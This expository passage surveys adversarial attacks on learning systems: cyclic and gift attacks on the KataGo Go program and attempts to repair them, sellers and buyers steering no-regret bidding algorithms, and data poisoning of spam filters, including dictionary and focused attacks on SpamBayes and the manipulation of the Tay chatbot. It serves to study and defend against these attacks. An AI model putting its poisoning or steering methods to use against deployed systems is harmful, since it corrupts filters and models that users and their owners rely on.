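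In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, which didn't learn from their losses. When the attacking program looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against a copy that hardly searched and moved on to copies that searched more as it began to win.

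The attacker found a strategy now called the *cyclic attack*. In this attack, it lets KataGo surround one of its own groups with a closed ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, but it treats the ring as safe until it is too late, and loses the whole ring.

The attacker won 97 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72 percent when KataGo used 10 million. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about a tenth of what KataGo's network had needed.

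The attacker is otherwise a poor player, and amateurs beat it by capturing the inner group. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Adding the attack to the training games

KataGo learns by playing against itself. In December 2022 its developer, David Wu, set 0.08 percent of these games to start from hand-picked positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more positions that KataGo misjudged.

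Retraining worked against the original attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the May 2023 network beat the original attacker in 94 percent of 2,000 games without search. But when the researchers continued training the attacker against that network, the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did the same to two later networks. The training totals in the table include the attacker's earlier training.

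| KataGo network | New attacker wins, 4,096 visits | New attacker wins, 65,536 visits | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Share of the network's own training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| May 2023 | 47% | – | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 4,476 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 3,671 | 9% |

The attackers' win rates show that well over a year of this training had not removed the weakness. The rise in those rates doesn't necessarily mean that KataGo became easier to beat, because the attackers trained in different ways and for different lengths of time.

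Tseng and colleagues also found a second kind of attack, the *gift attack*. They trained another attacker, starting from an early version of the original one that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 visits, and training it took 6 percent as much compute as training that network. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one in return. That return capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives.

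In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91 percent to zero, and the cyclic attacker's from 65 to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker in the last row of the table, which builds a larger ring. Because they started from an attacker they already had, this took only 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7 percent of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

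An attacker may not need a computer during the game. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the large-ring games and then beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu's method repaired weaknesses after others had found them. Tseng and colleagues' second defense looks for them in advance. They began with KataGo's 2022 network and the original attacker, and repeated two steps nine times:

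1. They trained the network further, with 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
2. They froze the new network and trained the attacker further until it won often enough or had used up its computing budget.

With 256 visits, the network soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker it was training against. The final network also beat all the earlier attackers. But it did much worse against the ninth attacker, which the researchers trained only as a test, and against two others that had never played the intermediate networks:

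| Attacker | Training (GPU-days) | Share of the network's training | KataGo's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ninth in the series | 7,337 | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| | | | 65,536 | 42% |
| New, from an early version of the original | 1,401 | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| | | | 4,096 | 4% |
| New, from the finished original | 2,434 | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| | | | 4,096 | 5% |

Tseng and colleagues also report that the ninth attacker won 90 percent of its games, but they don't state how much KataGo searched. The attacker won 59 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits, so the higher figure probably comes from games in which KataGo searched less.

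The two new attackers nearly stopped winning when KataGo searched more, so the nine rounds of retraining did protect it against attacks trained with little compute. Tseng and colleagues do not claim that the network is safe from these attackers at high search settings. The original attacker made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, and the new ones might do the same with longer training.

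The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against the networks they were training to beat, so a defender who stopped after the eighth round could have wrongly concluded that the defense had worked. The ninth attacker, with about three times as much additional training as the eighth, beat every network in the series, even at 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

All the Go programs that had lost to the cyclic attack probably used *convolutional* networks, which combine information from small neighborhoods of the board. A ring can stretch across much of the board, so such a network might fail to recognize it as one group. A *transformer* can directly relate any two parts of the board. For their third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type designed for images.

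They trained this network once, for 563 GPU-days, and estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at about 32,768 visits. The original attacker won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, a new version of the attacker won 78 percent at 65,536 visits.

That attacker used 2,632 GPU-days of training in total, almost five times as many as the transformer. This ratio is much higher than in the other tests mainly because the transformer had so little training, and it doesn't mean the transformer is a stronger defense. The attacker also beat a convolutional network that the researchers had trained for comparison, so the weakness it found is not unique to transformers.

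One position on a small 11-by-11 board isolates the misjudgment. Black is winning because White's stones form a ring that Black can capture. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning. Changing one stone so that the ring was no longer closed lowered the estimate to 1.7 percent, which is about right.

Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, it reduced the attack's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. But every defense in Tseng and colleagues' study also did well against the original attack.

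### Why the repairs didn't spread

A person who understands how to stop one cyclic attack can stop nearly all of them, but KataGo learned to stop only particular versions. From round to round, the attackers changed the size of the ring, its place on the board, or the shape of the group inside it, and each change made the network misjudge the ring again.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a short online summary of the study, a KataGo developer explains why this is hard to fix. The ring may or may not have a safe space inside it, the inner group may be alive or dead, and the groups around it may be close to capture or far from it, so the number of possible situations is enormous. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but they come up constantly when KataGo plays itself. Rings rarely do, and what the network learns from ordinary races doesn't seem to carry over to them. An attacker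 finds one or two of the many gaps, more or less by accident, and has no incentive to find the rest.

The gift attack has a similar cause. The same developer found that changing the rule about repeated positions doesn't change the network's predictions in gift-attack positions. The rule almost never matters, so training has done little to teach the network the few cases in which the rule decides the game.

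The retrained networks also shared a practical disadvantage with the original, because the attacker could play thousands of games against a copy, with no penalty for losing, and run the copy's network on any position. By contrast, Libratus, which repaired its poker strategy overnight, had opponents who could learn only from the hands they played.

Slightly random play did not protect KataGo either. The settings that Tseng and colleagues list include some randomness in its choice of moves, especially early in the game. This varies the moves, but the network still evaluates the ring incorrectly.

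### Replacing the network before an attacker can train

In these tests, the attacker could usually train against the network it would face, or one very close to it. A defender might instead replace the network before an attacker has time to train against it. Tseng and colleagues didn't test this, but some of their results show how well earlier attacks work against new networks.

The attacker that won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 network had never played that network. The researchers had trained it over several months on a series of KataGo releases, the last of which was slightly older. It also kept beating later releases, so a new network did not stop it until Wu repaired that particular weakness by adding positions from the attacker's games to KataGo's training.

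KataGo already changes networks often, though to make the program stronger, not to evade attackers. Its training site lists 958 networks since November 2020, or about one every two days. The large-ring attack took 293 GPU-days, which would be about three days for an attacker with 100 GPUs. But changing networks often doesn't help the defender much if the next network has the same weakness.

Attacks had mixed results against less closely related networks. The ninth attacker from the repeated training won 36 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although that network had a different design and different defensive training. The gift attack never beat the 2022 network or the vision transformer, even when they used only four visits.

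Random choice among networks would be a separate defense, because the attacker could know the whole pool and still not know which network it will meet. Tseng and colleagues didn't test this either, but their results allow a rough calculation. Suppose the defender has two networks, and the attacker must choose between two existing attacking programs. These are the attacker's win rates:

| | Network from the nine rounds | December 2023 network |
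|---|---:|---:|
| Ninth attacker in the series | 59% | 36% |
| Attacker trained on KataGo's 2023 releases | 5% | 65% |

The 5 percent seems to come from games at 256 visits, while the other figures are for 4,096. If the defender always uses one network, the attacker wins at least 59 percent of the time. If the defender uses the network from the nine rounds with probability $q$, the two attackers do equally well when

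$$59q+36(1-q)=5q+65(1-q),\qquad q\approx0.35.$$

Either attacker then wins about 44 percent of its games. Replacing the 5 percent with zero changes this by less than half a point.

Mixing the networks could help against these two attackers, because each is much better against one network than the other. But a real attacker could train against both networks at once and look for a ring that both misjudge. The ninth attacker's 36 percent win rate against a network it hadn't faced in training suggests that such rings exist. A proper test would give an attacker trained against both networks the same amount of computation as one trained against a single network.

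### What the defenses cost

The nine rounds made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66 percent of its games against the 2022 network it had started from, though it was still far stronger than any human. Training on Wu's hand-picked positions caused no obvious loss of strength, and the May 2024 network was slightly stronger than the one from December. But KataGo was also improving through ordinary training, which could have hidden a small loss.

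The vision transformer was slower to train than a convolutional network, and weaker for the same amount of computing during play.

Searching more before each move also helps, but increasing the search from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, which takes 16 times as much computing, cut the large-ring attacker's win rate only from 75 to 56 percent.

Over the nine rounds, training the network took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A defender who has to find the attacks as well as train against them needs compute for both. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or updating the network while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

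### KataGo's networks in 2026

KataGo has since adopted transformers, mainly for playing strength. It first supported them in an official release on July 29, 2026, and its developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. In late August they added the first transformers to the main training run. In September they wrote that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers.

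The newest network in the run has the highest rating. But the ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, which don't build rings as a strategy, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would do against an attacker. The announcements on KataGo's training site don't mention cyclic attacks.

Users can adopt a new network quickly. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the company, which sells computer analysis of Go games, moved its servers to the strongest transformer within about a week of its release. The switch gives customers better analysis, but it also means an attack developed on a downloaded copy of the network would probably work on the company's servers.

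The failure of the 2024 vision transformer casts some doubt on the new networks but doesn't prove that they share the weakness. The transformer had about 1 percent as much training as KataGo's own network of May 2024. Testing whether the new networks are vulnerable would require training a new attacker against a 2026 network.

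## Bidders and filters that keep learning

KataGo trained on games against itself and on positions its developer had chosen, so attackers couldn't add games of their own. Many other programs learn from the people they deal with. A pricing program learns from what customers buy, and a spam filter learns from the mail people send. An opponent who knows such a program's update rule can act in ways that make later versions easier to exploit.

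Suppose a seller's program offers a buyer one item a day for ten days. The program starts at 8 dollars, cuts the price by 2 dollars after each refusal, and otherwise keeps it the same. Each item is worth 10 dollars to the buyer. She gains 20 dollars if she buys every day at 8, but 48 dollars if she refuses at 8 and at 6 and then buys eight times at 4.

| Refusals before the first purchase | Price from then on | Buyer's gain | Seller's revenue |
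|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 54 |
| 2 | 4 | 48 | 32 |
| 3 | 2 | 56 | 14 |
| 4 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

A minimum price would limit the damage, but the seller would have to know how low to set it, and he was using the program to find that out. As with Timber Hill's trading program, randomizing wouldn't help, because if the price cuts still averaged 2 dollars, the buyer would gain just as much on average by refusing twice.

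### What regret leaves out

Many learning programs aim for low *regret*, which poker programs track separately for each decision. Here it compares the program's total earnings with those of the best single action, taken in every round:

$$\text{Regret}=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(a)-u_t(a_t)\big].$$

Here $u_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the program took. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. In a zero-sum game, a no-regret algorithm earns at least its equilibrium value on average in the long run, whatever the opponent does. But buying and selling isn't zero-sum, because both sides can gain from a trade.

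Regret also takes the other side's behavior as given. The buyer who refused at 8 and 6 behaved like someone who would never pay more than 4. Against such a buyer, a constant price of 4 would have brought in 40 dollars, and the seller earned 32, so his regret is only 8. But if he had committed to a price of 8 from the start, she would have had no reason to refuse, and he would have earned 80. Regret in its usual form misses this because a different early action may change how opponents play much later, as *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) explains.

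*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) therefore uses *strategic regret*. This is the revenue the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer, who accepts any price up to her value, minus the seller's actual revenue. In the example, the best fixed price is 10 and would have earned 100 dollars, so the strategic regret is 68.

### Luring a bidder and then overcharging it

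A learning buyer can also be exploited. Braverman, Mao and colleagues studied bidders that use *mean-based* algorithms in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017). These algorithms nearly always choose the action with the highest total earnings so far. More precisely, if one action's total is more than $\gamma T$ below another's, the algorithm picks it with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

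Several standard no-regret algorithms are both mean-based and randomized. Multiplicative Weights and EXP3 draw actions at random, favoring those with high reward totals, while Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader adds random noise to the totals. This randomness gives little protection, because an opponent only needs to know which action has a much higher total than the others.

In the paper's main example, scaled up to 1,200 auctions and whole dollars, one seller offers one item per auction to one buyer. The item is worth 1 dollar to the buyer half the time, 2 dollars a quarter of the time and 4 dollars a quarter of the time. The buyer's program keeps separate totals for each value. A fixed price of 1, 2 or 4 dollars would earn the seller about 1,200 dollars.

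The seller instead allows only two bids, 0 and 4. A bid of 0 gets nothing. A bid of 4 wins the item for free in the first 600 auctions and costs 4 dollars after that.

- When the item is worth 4 dollars, the program bids 4 throughout, since it never pays more than the item is worth.
- When it is worth 2, the program gains 2 dollars per auction in the first half and loses 2 in the second. The total for bidding 4 doesn't fall to zero until the last auction, so the program keeps overpaying.
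- When it is worth 1, the program gains 1 dollar per auction and then loses 3. The total reaches zero after auction 800, and the program starts bidding 0.

The seller collects 4 dollars in each of auctions 601 to 800 and in about half of the remaining 400, for a total of 1,600 dollars. Yet the buyer's program has no regret. At the two lower values its net gain is zero, the same as if it had never bid.

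The seller can get arbitrarily close to 2,400 dollars, the full value of the items to the buyer, by adding more possible bids and timing when each is cheap or expensive. The same auction works for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based bidders.

This auction is unusual because buyers have a reason to bid more than the item is worth to them. A buyer who never does so is safer, but the seller can still earn more than a fixed price would bring. Suppose buyers pay what they bid, and the seller accepts only bids of at least 2 dollars for the first 400 auctions and then lowers the minimum to 1. When the item is worth 4, a mean-based program keeps bidding 2 to the end, because that bid had built up a higher total profit while bids of 1 were losing. The seller earns 1,400 dollars.

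Braverman and colleagues explain that a bidder may keep paying 4 dollars for an item worth 2 because it can't tell whether high prices are the new norm or a passing anomaly. They show that a better algorithm avoids these losses. For each value, it also compares its earnings with what it would have earned by bidding as it did at lower values. When the item is worth 2 dollars, this comparison would show that it would have done better to stop after auction 800, as it did when the item was worth 1. Against this algorithm, no selling strategy does better in the long run than the best fixed price.

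### Swap regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis from auctions to general two-player games. They compared the opponent's earnings with the *commitment value*, which is what the opponent would earn per round by committing to a mixed strategy in advance, as the airport police do. Under mild conditions, the opponent can earn almost this much per round against any no-regret learner, and can sometimes earn more than the commitment value against a mean-based learner with three or more actions.

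This version of their example lists the opponent's payoff first:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent can't earn more than 0 by committing. It profits from Right only if it plays Bottom more than half the time, and the learner would then prefer Middle.

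But suppose a learner always picks the action with the highest total, and its opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows what each action would have earned by then.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right, from about here on |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

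The opponent earns nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the last 450, an average of 0.9 per round. Middle is the learner's best choice throughout the second half, but the losses it would have made earlier keep its total below Right's.

The learner's regret is still zero, because it earned 0 in total and no single action would have earned more. *Swap regret* is a stricter measure that detects the mistake. It takes all the rounds in which the learner played a given action, asks how much the best replacement would have earned in just those rounds, and adds up the improvements over all actions:

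$$\text{Swap regret}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\pi(a_t))-u_t(a_t)\big].$$

The function $\pi$ assigns a replacement to each action. Here, replacing Right with Middle would have gained 1 in each of 450 rounds, so the swap regret is 450.

Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an opponent can't earn more than the commitment value per round against a learner whose average swap regret goes to zero. If the learner's swap regret is small, Right must be close to a best response to the opponent's average mix in the rounds where the learner plays Right. In those rounds, the opponent therefore earns about what it could have earned by committing to that mix. The same is true of every other action the learner plays often. When the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning already ensures that its average swap regret goes to zero.

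A standard method converts a no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that having no swap regret is also necessary, since any learner without this property can lose more than the commitment value in some game. Even with this protection, the learner can do worse than at equilibrium, because the commitment value may be higher than what the opponent would get there. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the opponent's advantage may disappear very slowly, and that games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions.

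### Steering learners

Researchers now call it *steering* when one player uses a learner's update rule to influence the learner's behavior. Steering can be benign, as in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025), which uses incentives to guide learners toward a chosen outcome.

*No Coin Left Behind* (2026) considers how much an opponent can gain by steering in a zero-sum game, where the learner is safe only in the long run. The opponent knows how the learner will respond. The result depends on the *learning rate* $\eta$, which sets how strongly each round's result affects the learner's behavior. Over $T$ rounds, the opponent can force a regret of at least about

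$$\max\left(\frac{C_1}{\eta},\;C_2\,\eta\,T\right),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the game. If both are 1 and there are 10,000 rounds, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a regret of 100. Learning ten times faster or ten times slower raises it to 1,000. A slow learner takes too long to correct its mistakes, and a fast one overreacts to whatever the opponent just did.

Steering also requires information and computing power. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies a setting where neither player knows the other's payoffs, and notes that finding the best strategy against some no-regret algorithms can require a lot of computation.

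Evidence from live auctions is indirect. Braverman and colleagues cite a study by Nekipelov and others in which most advertisers on Microsoft's Bing search engine bid in a way consistent with no-regret learning. This doesn't show that the advertisers' programs were mean-based or that anyone exploited them. Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky that found strategic bidding in search-ad auctions, which lowered the sellers' revenue. There seems to be no public record of a seller using the lure-and-overcharge strategy in a real market.

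### Pricing when buyers are strategic

Amin and colleagues studied how sellers can protect themselves, with online advertising in mind. An auction with a single bidder works like a posted price, because the bidder only has to exceed the seller's minimum. The same advertiser may buy thousands of ad views a day, so it has many chances to influence later prices.

A simple protection is to make each price cut small. A buyer who refuses then loses a purchase today but saves little later. The more patient she is, the more she cares about later savings. If each round's gain is worth 90 percent as much to her as the previous round's, a long series of equal gains is worth ten times the first one, which Amin and colleagues would call a *horizon* of 10.

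Suppose an item is worth 10 dollars to the buyer, and the seller starts at 20 and cuts the price by a fixed percentage after each refusal. From a formula in the paper, one can calculate a floor below which it wouldn't pay her to push the price:

| Price cut | Refusals by a truthful buyer | Floor, horizon 10 | Floor, horizon 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 69 | $9.00 | $0.90 |
| 20% | 4 | $2.67 | $0.04 |

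Small cuts protect the seller well against an impatient buyer, but even a truthful buyer will refuse 69 times before the seller makes his first sale. Even small cuts may not protect him against a very patient buyer.

For buyers whose value varies from round to round, Amin and colleagues propose learning in phases. In the first part of each phase, the seller tries every price on a list several times. He then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase, whatever the buyer does. Her answers during the second part don't affect any price, so she has no reason to lie then. If she lies during the first part, she misses good purchases and has to wait for the benefit.

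A patient buyer can limit what any pricing algorithm earns. If prices are measured as a share of the highest possible price, every algorithm has a strategic regret of at least one twelfth of the buyer's horizon against some buyer. When the buyer values future gains as much as present ones, this minimum loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018) finds that a seller gains nothing from changing prices over time if the seller and buyer are equally patient.

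Ad sellers can take advantage of impatient buyers, such as a movie studio that has little use for ads long after the premiere. In the ten-day example, a buyer who values each day's gain half as much as the previous day's does best to buy immediately at 8 dollars.

The seller could also draw every price at random and ignore the buyer's answers. She would then have no reason to lie, and the seller would soon learn what she is willing to pay. But if she is patient and knows that he will later use what he learns to set prices, she has a reason to lie again.

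Having many buyers helps more. If ten different people each came on one day, none of them would gain by refusing a price of 8, because only the others would benefit from the price cut. A seller who learns one price from all his customers is therefore harder to manipulate than one who learns a separate price for each. This protection is weaker if one customer makes most purchases or several coordinate.

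### Poisoned training data

Someone who doesn't trade with a program may still be able to influence it by *data poisoning*, putting harmful examples into its training data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how this could disable SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organization retrained the filter regularly, such as weekly, on everyone's mail.

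SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

$$P(w)=\frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)}.$$

Here $s(w)$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word $w$, and $h(w)$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 suggests spam. The filter adjusts the scores of rare words and then combines the most informative word scores into a score for the whole message.

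In a *dictionary attack*, the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter correctly learns that these messages are spam, but the words in them become suspicious too. Suppose the training data holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and the attacker adds 100. Before the adjustment for rare words, the scores change like this:

| Word appears in | Score before | Score after |
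|---|---:|---:|
| 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages | 0.09 | 0.83 |

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on real mail. With 10,000 training messages, 101 attack messages (about 1 percent) made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. Most users would then be better off turning the filter off, and they would see the attacker's spam.

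The 1 percent figure understates how much the attacker has to send, because the attack messages were very long. At 2 percent of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length might have stopped this version of the attack, though the researchers expected attackers to adapt.

A *focused attack* needs far less text. A company that wants to block a competitor's bid, for example, can send spam containing words that the bid is likely to include. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30 percent of the words in each target message, the filter changed its classification of 12 of the 20 targets.

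The first of the researchers' two defenses tested each message before using it for training. They trained small filters with and without the message, and rejected it if it caused too many errors on other mail. This caught every dictionary attack in a small test and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against focused attacks because the message the attacker wanted blocked had not arrived yet, so it wasn't in the test mail.

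The second defense adjusted the filter's score thresholds for labeling a message as spam. This stopped the filter from labeling legitimate mail as spam, but the filter then marked nearly all real spam as "unsure".

Attackers have tried to manipulate much larger deployed filters. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar ones through. He doesn't say how much effect these attempts had.

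Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a less certain case of poisoning. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after it posted racist and sexist messages. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes Microsoft as blaming a coordinated effort by some users, and reports that Tay first parroted offensive messages and later generated its own. A student newspaper article, *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016), reports that users could make Tay post a message by telling it "repeat after me".

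A program can repeat a message without learning anything. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and the later posts could have come from such learning. But there seems to be no detailed public account of whether users' messages changed Tay's model, or how.

### How quickly to learn from new data

Frequent retraining shortens the time an attacker can use a known flaw, but it may also give more influence to recent data, some of which an attacker may have supplied. Suppose an owner updates a model every week, giving that week's data weight $w$ and everything learned earlier weight $1-w$. If the new data corrects an old mistake, a share $(1-w)^k$ of the mistake remains after $k$ weeks.

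| Weight of the newest week | Weeks to remove 90% of an old mistake | Influence of one week of entirely false data |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 45 | 5% |
| 20% | 11 | 20% |
| 50% | 4 | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

A low weight on new data protects against a short attack but not a persistent one. An attacker who supplies 10 percent of the data every week will eventually account for 10 percent of what the model has learned, whatever the weight. Training on a random sample of the data doesn't help either, since the attacker's average share of the sample is the same.

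An owner can choose how often to retrain separately from how much weight to give recent data, for example by retraining every day on a full year of mail. One hundred poisoned messages make up 1 percent of a training set of 10,000 but 10 percent of a set that contains only the last 1,000. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defenses assume that only a small fraction of the data is poisoned, which may not be true when a model learns from one batch at a time.

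Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied methods that limit how far each new batch of data can move a model that keeps learning. They found that if an attacker can shift the data in a constant share of batches, no method of this kind can guarantee that the model will keep approaching the right answer, because a malicious shift can look exactly like a real change in the world. This doesn't mean that every such attack will succeed.

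If the attacker can poison only a limited number of batches, the owner can try to detect them. A sudden large change in the model could come from a poisoned batch or from a clean batch that corrects earlier poisoning. Hu and Duan tell these cases apart by comparing two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the effect of everything before them. They prove that if the owner uses this check to reject suspicious batches, the model still converges to the right answer.

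Slow poisoning is harder to detect. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes attacks that could shift a model through a series of small changes. If an owner accepts any update that lowers accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, twenty updates that each lower it by 0.9 points would all pass, for a total loss of 18 points. Comparing each new model with a much older one, as well as with the previous one, would reveal the decline.

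Bursztein recommends several precautions for systems that learn from users. The owner should limit how much training data any one person or small group can supply. Before release, the owner should run the new and old models side by side on the same traffic and compare their answers. The new model should also have to pass a fixed test on known attacks and normal content.

A fixed test catches broad damage like that of the dictionary attack, but it can miss a focused attack on cases it doesn't include. It also becomes outdated, so the owner has to add new cases, preferably from sources that attackers can't influence.

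Delaying training on new data gives the owner time to check it. If investigators usually take three days to identify fake accounts, waiting a week before training on users' reports lets the owner remove most of the false ones. But the delay also lets new spam through for longer. To limit this, an owner can delay only the data that users supply and immediately add attacks that staff have confirmed, much as KataGo's developer added positions from known attacks.

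If a poisoned model gets through anyway, the owner can go back to an earlier version, provided they kept one from before the attack began. Going back also restores any flaws that later updates had fixed. The owner must then find and remove the poisoned data before retraining, or the next model will learn from it again.
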